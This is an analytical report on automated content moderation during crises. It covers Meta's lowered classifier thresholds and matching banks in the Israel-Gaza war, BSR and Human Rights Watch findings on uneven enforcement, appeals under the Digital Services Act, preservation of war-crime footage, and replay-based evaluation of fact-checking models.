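In December 2023 the Oversight Board ruled on two videos that Meta's software had removed. A classifier removed one, which showed dead and injured people near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, and a matching bank removed the other, which showed an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. The lower classifier thresholds could have affected only the first removal.

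Meta's rules at the time banned videos showing internal organs outside a medical setting but allowed other images of violent death behind a warning screen. When Meta reviewed the Al-Shifa video again, it could not tell whether organs were visible and called the post borderline. It added that even if organs were visible, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. The caption condemned the attack and tagged human rights and news organisations. But the Oversight Board observed that Meta's software did not appear to be set up to use a warning screen when a caption condemned the violence.

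The Board said only that the lower threshold may have contributed to this removal. Meta's software also rejected the user's appeal because the classifier had "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules. If the score was high by ordinary standards, the usual threshold would have removed the video too. Raising a threshold does not prevent wrongful removals when the classifier gives those posts high scores, and a classifier that does not account for a post's purpose will often misclassify records of war.

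The Board accepted that a platform may temporarily restrict more speech in a crisis, but it distinguished the October attack from conditions in Gaza in November. By then, attackers were no longer using social media to broadcast atrocities. Residents' footage had also become more valuable because journalists had limited access to Gaza and internet connections were unreliable. Wrongly removing footage therefore did more harm than it had in October, and one of the main reasons for removing more had weakened. These changes called for a higher threshold for removing this kind of footage, but five weeks after the attack Meta was still using the lower emergency threshold.

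The hostage video shows how a matching bank can become outdated as events change. Meta's rules banned footage of visible victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, even in posts that condemned it. The company wanted to protect the hostages' dignity and stop people from using the videos to celebrate Hamas. It added the videos to matching banks so that its software would remove every copy it recognised, but it didn't apply the usual account penalties. The software removed a copy that a Facebook user posted about a week after the attack, with a caption urging people to watch it to understand the horror of that day.

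By then, hostages' families were sharing such videos to demand their release, and the woman's own family was using this one. From about 16 October the Israeli government showed footage of the attack to journalists, while other people were denying that the atrocities had happened. According to the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, Meta responded in stages:

| Date in 2023 | Meta's rule on videos of the kidnappings |
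|---|---|
| 7 October | Remove them all, whatever the caption |
| About 20 October | Allow them behind a warning screen if the purpose is to condemn, inform or call for release, but only from accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review |
| 16 November | Allow them from everyone on the same terms, but only in new posts |
| 5 December | Announce the exception publicly |

For almost four weeks, accounts on the list could share footage that other users could not. Meta said it had started with these accounts because it was unsure whether it had enough reviewers. The Board agreed with the original ban and the exception, but found that Meta had taken too long to extend the exception to other users.

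The removal had followed Meta's rules at the time, so an audit that day would have counted it as correct. In the Board's view, it became a mistake because people's reasons for sharing the footage changed and Meta was too slow to change the rule.

### Comment filters at 80%, 40% and 25%

Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* that after hateful comments surged on Instagram, Meta's managers tightened the automatic filters that hide comments. Hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so the managers tightened the filters again, but only there.

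According to the Journal, Meta normally hid a comment when its system was at least 80% certain it broke the rules. Meta cut this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, then to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. A December 2023 letter from the Office of Elizabeth Warren and Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* give the same figures, but both took them from the Journal, so they are not independent confirmation.

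Meta confirmed to Warren that it had lowered the confidence level at which it acted automatically, but according to her follow-up letter it did not acknowledge a separate threshold for Palestinians. However, a Meta spokesperson had defended that threshold to the Journal, so the report is hard to doubt. The figures apply only to hidden comments, and the Board did not say in its two rulings how far Meta lowered the thresholds for removing posts.

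If the scores are calibrated, each of these thresholds implies how bad Meta considered wrongly hiding a harmless comment compared with missing a hateful one. At 80%, wrongly hiding a harmless comment counts as four times as bad (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). At 25%, missing a hateful comment counts as three times as bad (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1).

| Threshold | Where Meta reportedly used it | Judgment it implies |
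|---|---|---|
| 80% | Normal setting | A false removal is 4 times as bad as a missed comment |
| 40% | Much of the Middle East | A missed comment is 1.5 times as bad as a false removal |
| 25% | Palestinian territories | A missed comment is 3 times as bad as a false removal |

Within two weeks, the filter's weight on missed violations in Palestinian users' comments, relative to false removals, had therefore risen twelvefold. Some increase was reasonable, since threats do more harm during a war and hiding a comment is milder than deleting a post. But Meta never publicly argued for such a large increase.

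The effect on users depends on how many comments fall between the old and new thresholds. Suppose a classifier with calibrated scores rates 1,000 comments at 90%, another 1,000 at 60% and a third 1,000 at 30%.

| Threshold | Comments hidden | Correctly hidden | Wrongly hidden | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 40% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 75% |
| 25% | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 60% |

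Lowering the threshold from 40% to 25% hides another 300 hateful comments and 700 harmless ones. Only 30% of these additional comments broke a rule, so the overall precision of 60% overstates the accuracy of this last step.

Meta's spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold to get the same results as in other regions. This argument is weak if the scores are calibrated, because a comment that scores 30% is then just as likely to be harmless in Ramallah as in Beirut. If a region produces more hateful comments, more of its comments score above 40% and the filter already hides more of them.

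A lower threshold could make sense if missed comments from the region did more harm, or if the classifier scored comments in Palestinian Arabic too low. The second may be true, since the Journal reported that Meta's tools had performed poorly on the dialect. But a classifier that is inaccurate in a dialect may also give harmless comments high scores, and a lower threshold hides more of those. Recalibrating the scores against decisions by people who speak the dialect would address the problem more directly.

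Trying to reach the same level of hate everywhere also means that harmless users lose more of their own comments in places where their neighbours write more hateful ones.

### Uneven errors in Arabic and Hebrew

Lowering a classifier's threshold has no effect in a language where the classifier is not running. According to the March 2024 letter, Meta had admitted internally in October 2023 that it was not using its Hebrew hostile speech classifier on Instagram because the classifier did not work well enough. A measure that officially covered every language could therefore hide many more comments in Arabic but not in Hebrew. This left Arabic speakers more exposed to false removals and the targets of hate in Hebrew less protected.

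Meta had known about this imbalance for at least a year. In May 2021 a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to protests, Hamas rocket fire and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. After a recommendation from the Oversight Board, Meta commissioned BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, to review its conduct. BSR interviewed Meta staff and people affected by the conflict, analysed internal data on enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew, and examined individual removals and account restrictions.

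BSR's review, published in September 2022, found that Meta had wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew. Without waiting for user reports, Meta's systems also flagged potentially violating posts much more often in Arabic, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. In Hebrew, the bigger problem appeared to be violating posts that Meta missed, partly because it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors just before the crisis. BSR found both kinds of mistake in both languages, including wrongful removals of Israeli users' posts.

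BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the models were trained on decisions by reviewers who may not have understood it. On peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta did not have enough Arabic or Hebrew speakers to handle them.

BSR found unintentional bias in Meta's policies and systems, which looked neutral but affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently from others. It found no evidence that Meta had intended to harm any group. Part of the difference came from Meta's rules on dangerous organisations, which draw on US terrorism lists. Hamas governed Gaza, so people there were more likely to break those rules when they discussed ordinary politics.

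The review could not show how much less accurate Meta's moderation was in Arabic, because BSR did not know how many posts Meta should have removed or how often users broke the rules in each language. Suppose 1,000 Arabic-speaking users write 200 borderline posts and Meta wrongly removes 20, while 1,000 Hebrew-speaking users write 100 and Meta wrongly removes 10. Arabic speakers then face twice as many wrongful removals per user, although Meta wrongly removes 10% of borderline posts in both languages. They bear a greater burden either way, but the remedy depends on whether Meta's moderation is less accurate in Arabic or Arabic speakers write more borderline posts. BSR also relied on data from Meta that it considered too weak to publish in detail.

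A company can also remove too little in languages it neglects. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) describes internal documents showing that anti-Muslim hate speech in India went unflagged because Facebook lacked moderators and filters for Hindi and Bengali.

Meta made some of BSR's recommended changes before the next war and others only after it began. After October 2023, the company directed Arabic posts to more suitable reviewers and added resources for moderating Hebrew, according to Meta (2024). In November 2024, more than two years after the review and 13 months after the attack, it added a system that sends posts to the reviewers most likely to understand a particular Arabic dialect. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. The company expected the dialect system to reduce errors but gave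 no error rates from before or after the change.

### Human Rights Watch's collection of cases

In October 2023 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch asked people on Instagram, X and TikTok, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, to report any online censorship related to Israel and Palestine. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports by email. Researchers examined screenshots, notices from the platforms and other evidence. They discarded cases that were poorly documented, were unrelated to the subject or could have involved incitement.

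Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) describes 1,050 cases. In 1,049 of them, Facebook or Instagram removed or suppressed peaceful support for Palestinians, and the other involved support for Israel. The cases came from more than 60 countries, and most of the posts were in English.

The collection is good evidence that certain mistakes happened repeatedly, even if it is not a representative sample. Instagram removed a picture of a dead father holding his dead daughter under its rules on nudity and sexual activity, though both were fully clothed. Meta removed comments such as "Ceasefire Now" from hundreds of users as spam. It also removed posts that mentioned Hamas neutrally, although its rules allowed them.

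The 1,050 cases are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common the errors were or whether Meta treated one side worse. People who had lost a post and followed Human Rights Watch were more likely to see its appeal and respond. The researchers did not collect posts that Meta had correctly left up, so they had no total to compare with the 1,050. Human Rights Watch warns that the split of 1,049 to one does not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship.

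The collection also cannot show how many of the removals resulted from Meta's emergency thresholds. The thresholds applied to posts from Israel and Gaza, while many of the cases came from other countries. Human Rights Watch also blames Meta's rules on dangerous organisations, its inconsistent exceptions for newsworthy posts, and requests from governments. Israel's Cyber Unit, which asks platforms to remove posts, had reportedly sent 9,500 requests by mid-November, nearly 60% of them to Meta. Some of the removals would probably have happened even if Meta had left its thresholds unchanged.

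BSR's data and Human Rights Watch's cases both point to too many false removals of posts by or supporting Palestinians. Because the two sources have different weaknesses, their agreement makes this general finding fairly strong. Neither can show how many extra false removals Meta accepted for each dangerous post it caught.

### YouTube in 2020

The pandemic provided something closer to an experiment. In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and announced that software would remove more videos without human review. In its most sensitive areas, including violent extremism and child safety, it accepted more false removals to miss fewer dangerous videos. Removals in these areas more than tripled. YouTube's published figures show the overall change from one quarter to the next.

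| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals and the success rate of appeals both almost doubled, so reinstatements rose about fourfold. One would expect this if software was removing many videos that a reviewer would have left up.

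The share of all removals that were wrong can't be read from these figures, because fewer than 3% of removals were appealed. YouTube reversed about half of those, which probably overstates the overall error rate, since users who believe they have followed the rules are more likely to appeal. The reversals made up 1.4% of all removals, but some users with a good case never appealed, so the true rate was higher. If 5% of the removals that nobody appealed were mistakes, there were about 550,000 more false removals, over three times as many as YouTube corrected.

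It is also hard to separate the effects of losing reviewers from those of deliberately removing more videos. YouTube made both changes at once, and people's online habits changed during the lockdowns. The table does not show how many dangerous videos stayed up, so it measures one side of the trade-off better than the other.

Relying on software does not always increase removals. Facebook also sent reviewers home that spring, and it acted on less content about suicide and self-harm, where it depended heavily on people. YouTube could remove more because it had classifiers for the material and was willing to act on lower scores. By September 2020 it was sending more decisions back to human reviewers.

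### Christchurch and matching banks

Software can remove many posts with much less guesswork when it looks for copies of a known video. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. According to Facebook, fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, and none of them reported it during the broadcast. The first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video after a call from the police, when it had about 4,000 views.

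Facebook's classifiers had not recognised the attack. The company explained that the classifiers needed many examples to learn from and that such events were rare. A system that reacted to any similar images might also have flagged large numbers of harmless videos, such as streams of shooting games.

After Facebook found the original, it added the video's fingerprint to a matching bank, which software used to look for copies. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of them at upload, before anyone could see them. At one minute per copy, a person would have needed 25,000 hours to do the same work.

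Up to 300,000 copies still appeared on the site before Facebook removed them, not counting any it never found. People had cropped the video, added text or filmed it playing on another screen, which can change the fingerprint too much for it to match. Facebook added each altered version it found to the bank and began to match the soundtrack as well, since a recording of a screen may look different but sound much the same. It shared fingerprints of more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies through an industry group, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

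Deciding to remove the Christchurch video was easier than most decisions in a crisis. The gunman had made the footage to spread his message, and nobody needed to watch it to stay safe. Once Facebook knew what the video was, its software only had to recognise it, without estimating whether it was authentic or broke a rule.

### How the same tools multiply a mistake

The software blocks matches to a wrongly banked item as efficiently as matches to a correctly banked one. If someone had banked an authentic warning by mistake, and as many people had tried to share it, the same software would have blocked it more than a million times. Meta made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when it wrongly banked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia.

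A similar tool caused a serious error at Meta in May 2021. An employee of an outside contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list into a list of blocked hashtags. The Treasury list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and #AlAqsa ended up on Meta's list. Instagram then hid the hashtag from everyone who searched for it, while people were using it to discuss events at Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered during prayers. Meta learned of the block on 11 May and explained it publicly the next day.

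BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve additions to such lists and that the company check new entries. In *Oversight Board Issues First Expedited Decisions About Israel-Hamas Conflict*, the Oversight Board also repeated an earlier recommendation that Meta reassess banked items when users often appeal their removal successfully. Because this reassessment depends on successful appeals, it helps only after many users have already lost posts.

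Trying to catch altered copies also produces more accidental matches. Suppose a bank contains 800 versions of a video, and each wrongly matches one in 10 million unrelated uploads. On a platform with 50 million uploads a day, each version would cause five false matches a day, and the whole bank would cause 4,000. Looser matching, which catches more altered copies, would raise that number.

Even a perfect match can lead to a mistake because the fingerprint covers the footage and not the caption. A supporter of the Christchurch gunman and a journalist reporting on the attack could post the same ten seconds. A platform may reasonably ignore the poster's purpose when the footage is an attacker's complete recording, but that purpose is often the most important fact about a post when victims' families or witnesses are sharing the footage.

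A bank can also apply measures milder than removal to matching posts. When Meta restored the Al-Shifa video, it added a separate copy to a bank with an instruction to leave identical videos up behind a warning screen and show them only to adults. This kept other users' posts of the video from being removed by the same mistake.

### When aggressive removal is justified

Meta generally defends emergency measures as limited and temporary. In *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk* (2022), Meta says it may more strongly demote posts that probably break a rule while it reviews them. It admits that this also affects posts its systems have judged wrongly. Meta says it turns such measures off when the risk subsides and the signals it monitors return to normal.

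Requiring stronger evidence before acting has drawbacks too. In January 2025 Meta restricted automatic detection to the most severe violations and began to rely on user reports for the rest. It also raised the confidence it required before demoting a post, according to FIRE, an American free-speech group. FIRE welcomed the changes because automated systems produce false positives.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate later counted abusive Facebook comments aimed at members of the US Congress. Violent threats quadrupled after the change, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

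The rise is too large to dismiss, and Meta's own reports show that it had halved the amount of harmful content it removed automatically. But American politics also changed over the period, and the count included no comparison group from a platform that had kept its filters. The count also covered only the posts that Meta missed, while critics of its conduct in 2023 had mostly counted false removals, so we can't tell from either set of figures where the threshold should have been.

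The case for aggressive removal is strongest when attackers broadcast their own violence. Showing the victims is part of the attack, and each copy can humiliate survivors, encourage imitators or pressure a government. The Oversight Board, which objected to many of Meta's removals during the war, accepted the initial ban on hostage videos for reasons like these. A platform can reduce the harm from removal by preserving the original for investigators and letting journalists describe what happened.

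The argument is much weaker for footage filmed by victims and witnesses, although a classifier may detect the same blood and weapons in it. A lower threshold for graphic violence affects this footage as well as the attackers', and most people who film a bombed hospital are not the attackers. Adding to a matching database only the specific videos that specialists have identified as attackers' broadcasts is therefore safer than lowering the threshold for every violent video from the region.

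A platform that lowers a threshold can limit the damage by hiding or demoting posts until a person reviews them, and removing only those with higher scores. It can also have reviewers check a random sample of the posts that score between the old and new thresholds. If only 30 of 100 break a rule, managers know on the first day that the lower threshold is producing more than two wrong decisions for every correct one. Meta left its thresholds unchanged during the June 2025 war, so lowering them is a decision that someone at the company has to make and can reverse.

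## Appeals, restoration and preserved evidence

When a platform returns to its normal thresholds, the posts its software removed during the crisis stay removed, so someone has to find and review them. That is possible only if the platform has kept the posts and recorded why it took them down.

### Making a removal reversible

Suppose that on the first day of a war, software removes a video of a bombed street because it scored 0.62 for graphic violence. The platform's usual threshold is 0.80, but managers have lowered it to 0.50. A useful record would contain the score, both thresholds, the rule as it stood that day, and any facts still unknown, such as when the video was filmed. When managers return the threshold to 0.80, staff can use these records to find and reconsider every post removed with a score between 0.50 and 0.80, rather than having to wait for users to complain.

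The user also needs to know which rule the platform applied and whether software made the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain both, and the Oversight Board has recommended that Meta tell users when automation acts against their posts. People who get no clear reason can't say what the platform got wrong. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta was still suspending the accounts of organisations and individuals without giving a clear reason.

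When a platform removes a post, it should set a time for a second look, because the post will get no new views and a queue ranked by views will never bring it back to a reviewer. The right time depends on when better evidence is likely to arrive, which may be 15 minutes for a rumour about a dam and a day for a strike that someone has to check against satellite images. Second looks take reviewers' time, so a platform might reserve them for posts that were spreading fast or that only the emergency threshold had caught.

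Platforms should also reopen old decisions when the rules or the facts change. Meta's 2023 exception for hostage videos covered only new posts, so Meta did not restore the copy a Facebook user had shared in October until the Oversight Board selected the case. Meta could not safely have restored every copy at once, because the exception depended on the poster's purpose and some people might have shared the video to celebrate Hamas. But a list of past matches to the video would have let reviewers start with the most widely shared copies.

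The last step is to apply the correction to every copy by changing the entry in the matching bank, restoring the posts it removed and cancelling any penalties. Other companies may need to act too. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*, published in September 2020, reports that the industry's shared database held more than 300,000 fingerprints of "terrorist" content that July. Small companies probably remove matches automatically because they can't afford to review each one. If one company wrongly adds a video and later restores it on its own site, the fingerprint can keep causing removals elsewhere until someone withdraws it.

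Corrections that don't depend on appeals can reach many more users. In the first quarter of 2020, Facebook restored 22,900 posts that it had removed as terrorist propaganda after their owners appealed, and another 199,200 that nobody had appealed. It may have found a mistake that affected many posts at once. For graphic violence, the category most likely to include footage of war, it restored 119,500 posts after appeals and only 1,500 without one. A witness who lost such a video and did not appeal had almost no chance of getting it back.

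### What a late restoration recovers

Suppose a post would get 90% of its views in its first 24 hours, with views falling by the same percentage each hour. The share of views still to come after t hours is then 10^(−t/24).

| Time until restoration | Largest share of its views the post can regain |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 6 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 32% |
| 24 hours | 10% |
| 48 hours | 1% |

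By the time a platform has taken two days to review an appeal, the post has lost nearly its whole audience, though the platform may consider that fast. The loss is even greater if the feed favours recent posts. The platform could make up for the delay by showing the restored post to more people, as long as it keeps the original date visible. Yesterday's evacuation notice, presented as new, might send drivers onto a road that has since closed.

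Posts also lose their value at different rates. A volunteer's wildfire warning restored the next day can't help anyone who needed to leave that night, while footage of an air strike may be useful to journalists and courts for years. Reviewers should therefore look at removed warnings first, even when a removed war video had a larger audience.

### Appeals decided by the classifier that removed the post

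In the Al-Shifa case, Meta's software rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, and no person reviewed the post either when it was removed or on appeal. The user was disputing that score, so using it to decide the appeal was circular.

An appeal corrects errors only to the extent that it brings in new information or a judge who makes different mistakes. Suppose software removes 1,000 videos, 100 of them wrongly, and all the owners appeal. If the same classifier checks the same files against the same threshold, it will confirm all 1,000 removals. A different model trained on the same past decisions might find 20 of the mistakes, and a reviewer who understands the captions might find 80 (both numbers are invented).

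The big advantage of automation here is speed. In the example above, a post restored after an hour can regain 91% of its views, compared with 10% for one that waits a day for a reviewer. A platform could have a second model read the caption and the user's explanation, provisionally restore the post if it disagrees with the first model, and send the remaining appeals to people. Software could then correct some mistakes quickly while leaving any rejection to a person. Organised groups could appeal every removal and get some calls for violence back online, so provisional restoration is better suited to graphic footage than to suspected incitement.

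### Article 20 of the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the Act gives users in the EU at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, free of charge, which is long enough to appeal after an internet blackout or an evacuation. The platform must give the user a reasoned answer and, if the complaint is justified, reverse its decision "without undue delay", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

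The requirement applies to complaints, so a platform may still automate the initial removal. It would rule out an appeal like the one over Al-Shifa, which was decided on a score alone. How much human work it requires is less clear. Read strictly, it means a person has to consider each complaint, but a looser reading could let experts supervise a largely automated system, check samples and step in when it goes wrong. A reviewer who has ten seconds and sees the classifier's score next to an "uphold" button might satisfy the wording while adding very little.

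"Without undue delay" also sets no fixed deadline, and a delay that seems reasonable for a holiday photograph may be far too long for a warning. The right belongs to users in the EU, so a witness posting from Gaza or Tehran can't rely on it.

In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users in the EU explain their appeals or attach evidence, RTÉ reported. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments to change this legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026).

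This could matter a great deal for crisis footage, because a witness could attach new information that a repeated classifier check lacks, such as the original recording, a second video from another angle or a photograph of the street. But somebody has to be able to judge that evidence. Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026) quotes Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored monitors online censorship and has documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year. She wants Meta to explain who will examine the attachments and what part automation will play, and the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. The Commission said that closing this part of its case did not mean it had found Meta fully compliant, but it has no open case on Meta's moderation or complaint routes.

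Users who lose an appeal can still go to outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which found the platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases (Glismann 2026, *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*). These bodies offer an independent review, but the user must go through another procedure to get it, and by then most of the post's audience has usually gone.

### What withholding penalties repaired

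In October 2023 Meta withheld strikes, its account penalties, for automatic matches to banked videos. This protected users' ability to post again but did not restore the removed videos for viewers. As Meta described it, the exemption covered only matches to a bank, so it would not have applied to the Al-Shifa video, which a classifier removed. Mistakes were especially likely in classifier removals because Meta had also lowered its classifiers' thresholds.

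Withholding strikes may also have reassured people less than it could have. Meta announced this policy but changed its rules on hostage videos several times without making each version clear. The Oversight Board warned that users may keep quiet if they fear losing their accounts over a mistake.

Dropping strikes also spares people who repeatedly post an attacker's video to celebrate it. A platform could instead record each strike as provisional and count it only after a person has confirmed the violation. Honest users would keep their accounts, and reviewers could still act against the few who had collected dozens of provisional strikes. The Board considered it reasonable for Meta to adjust or drop strikes when it applies a blanket rule to huge numbers of posts.

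### Removed footage as evidence

In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of a role in killing 33 people. The warrant relied largely on seven videos of killings, which had been posted on social media, some by his own unit. Alexa Koenig, then director of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, told BuzzFeed that video from Facebook was central to the case.

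That same month, YouTube announced that it was using machine learning to find and remove extremist videos. Classifiers can flag footage of atrocities from Syria as propaganda, sometimes correctly, since armed groups film their own crimes. A video that a platform has good reason to remove may therefore also be the most useful evidence against a killer.

The best record of what disappeared comes from Mnemonic, a non-profit organisation that copies and verifies footage of human rights abuses. By June 2020 its Syrian Archive had saved 1,748,358 YouTube videos, of which 361,061, or 21%, were no longer online. Of the 444,199 YouTube videos in its Yemeni Archive, 14% were no longer online. Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 posts and videos that it had cited as evidence in its reports and found 619 were unavailable.

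These figures include videos that users deleted or made private, so they don't show how many YouTube removed. YouTube's removals also can't all be attributed to software alone, because the company said that until March 2020 people reviewed extremist videos flagged by software before removing them. The figures also understate the loss by leaving out videos that disappeared before an archive could copy them. In early 2020, about half of the videos that YouTube removed after an automatic flag had no views, so investigators wouldn't know to request them.

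In July 2019 Nick Waters of Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, found a high-definition video of a 2015 air strike in Yemen that had killed at least 55 civilians. It showed the bomb falling and enough of the landscape to work out the location. The next day the video was gone, and Waters could not get a copy from YouTube. In 2020 he discovered that Mnemonic had saved a copy.

Archives also preserve evidence that the people responsible for an attack may delete. In 2015 the American-led coalition in Iraq posted a video of what it called a strike on a car-bomb factory. The buildings were the homes of Bassim Razzo and his brother, and the strike killed four members of the family. The coalition took the video down after a journalist asked about it, but she and her colleague had kept a copy.

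### Arrangements for keeping it

Human Rights Watch (2020) called for an independent body to preserve such material and make it available to investigators. It modelled the proposal on the American system for images of child sexual abuse. Under that system, companies remove the images, keep them for 90 days and send a copy to a non-profit centre, along with details such as the uploader's name, the date and the location. The centre may hold this material indefinitely and alert the police.

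The comparison is limited because images of child sexual abuse are illegal wherever they appear, so a company knows what to hand over. Whether a video of a dead man in a street is evidence of a war crime may depend on facts that emerge years later. Facebook took down 25.5 million pieces of graphic violent content in the first quarter of 2020, and most of them probably had nothing to do with war. A company must either keep far more than investigators need or select early and lose material that turns out to matter.

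Investigators can sometimes obtain removed material. Facebook preserved material from the accounts linked to Myanmar's military that it removed in 2018, and in August 2020 it gave some of this data to the United Nations body collecting evidence of crimes against the Rohingya. That same month it opposed a request for data from Gambia, which was suing Myanmar for genocide, arguing that an American law forbids companies to disclose users' communications. National police can often get a court order for removed posts, but international investigators mostly can't. Human Rights Watch knew of no case in which a company had given journalists or independent organisations access to material it had not put back online.

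A year later, when the Taliban took power in Afghanistan, Human Rights Watch (2021) joined Access Now, Amnesty International USA and Mnemonic in asking platforms to save possible evidence from the country. In December 2023 Meta told the Oversight Board that it kept all violating content for one year and was in the final stages of developing a consistent approach to evidence of atrocities. The Board wanted such evidence kept for longer and in a more accessible form.

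A year is a short time to preserve removed footage that may be evidence. In 2012 a Syrian armed group executed seven captured soldiers, and the New York Times published a video of the killings the following year. Swedish investigators found the video in 2016 while investigating Haisam Omar Sakhanh, an asylum seeker who appeared in it. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2017. If the only copy had been on a platform that removed it immediately and deleted it after a year, it would have been gone well before the Swedish investigators looked.

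### Protecting the people shown

A face, a street or the name of the person filming in a video can help convict a commander, but the same details can also lead his allies to a witness. The four organisations that wrote about Afghanistan therefore asked platforms to preserve the footage and to protect the privacy and security of vulnerable people connected with it.

A platform can avoid much of this conflict by deciding separately whether to show a video and whether to preserve it. It can remove a video of a hostage or prisoner from public view, which protects the person from humiliation, and still keep a sealed copy for investigators. Meta removes footage of a violent death when a family member asks. It could do so without destroying the last copy, although the family may reasonably object to a company keeping it.

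A sealed archive also has risks. Someone may break into it, or a government may demand the names of people who filmed its soldiers. The people shown have usually not agreed to have the footage stored, and many can't be asked. These risks grow with the size of the archive and the length of time it keeps material, which is a reason not to store every removed post forever. They are a weaker objection to keeping footage of apparent atrocities for more than a year, provided that the uploader's identity is stored separately and an independent body approves and logs each request for access. That body also needs the power to refuse a government that may be responsible for the atrocity.

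## Measuring performance when the truth arrives late

A platform can also use the posts and records it keeps for appeals and investigators to measure how well its systems performed. Because the facts usually become known late, evaluation starts before the crisis, with replays of earlier events, and ends weeks or months afterward, when staff compare a sample of decisions with what they have since learned.

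### Replaying earlier events

In a replay, staff run the current system on posts from a past event, giving it only the information that existed at a chosen moment. Evidence changes fastest at the start, so it makes sense to freeze it at 15 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours and 24 hours into the event. Each snapshot should contain the web pages, official statements, user reports and view counts from that moment.

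The table replays the invented example of a video captioned as a strike on a school, which turns out to be genuine.

| Time | New evidence | Probability that the caption is true | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The caption alone | 50% | Unknown |
| 1 hour | A search finds no earlier copy | 69% | Unknown |
| 6 hours | The building matches satellite images | 98% | True |
| 24 hours | Two independent videos show the same strike | Over 99% | True |

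A system that answers "true" at all four points matches the final facts every time, but its first two answers are guesses. Of 100 videos with the same evidence at 15 minutes, about 50 would be false, and the system would be wrong about those 50. The platform should therefore score each answer twice, once against the final facts and once against what a careful person could have concluded from the frozen evidence.

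Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a public test on this principle in *LiveFact*. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and 4,392 claims about them. Models saw only the evidence available three days before an event, on the day, or three days after it, and could call a claim real, fake or ambiguous. For each date, people judged whether the evidence was enough to settle the claim. With the earliest evidence, 84% of the claims were ambiguous, compared with 36% on the day and 34% three days later.

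The best of 22 models scored 72.4%, and capable models recognised unverifiable claims in the early evidence. They were more cautious than chatbots usually are when users ask about war footage, perhaps because "ambiguous" was one of the permitted answers. A model that called every claim ambiguous would be right 84% of the time on the earliest evidence, so Xu and colleagues also report a measure that gives each of the three answers equal weight.

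Three-day steps are too coarse for a riot or a burst dam. The claims may also be tidier than real rumours, because an OpenAI model wrote them and people then checked them.

Replays should include events that did not escalate, such as attacks that set off a day of rumours but no riot. A platform that replays only famous crises will learn how often it misses one, but not how often it raises a false alarm.

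### Keeping hindsight out of a replay

Until 27 May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. It then allowed them because the hypothesis had begun to attract serious attention. When a model judges a 2020 post on the subject today, its training data may include reports of the reversal, or a web search may return a later article. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) uses this case to introduce these two kinds of leak and measures both.

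A test for memory had the model Qwen3-14B judge 2,554 claims without any evidence, then judge them again with the names replaced by placeholders. The share of true claims that it recognised fell from 42% to 13%. For example, it rated as certainly true the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine, but rejected the same sentence without the names. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because most of the claims were false and rejecting them all would have scored 67.9%. Some of the fall in recognised true claims could be because claims without names are hard to judge. But a control model trained before the events did not show the same pattern, which suggests that Qwen3-14B was relying on memory.

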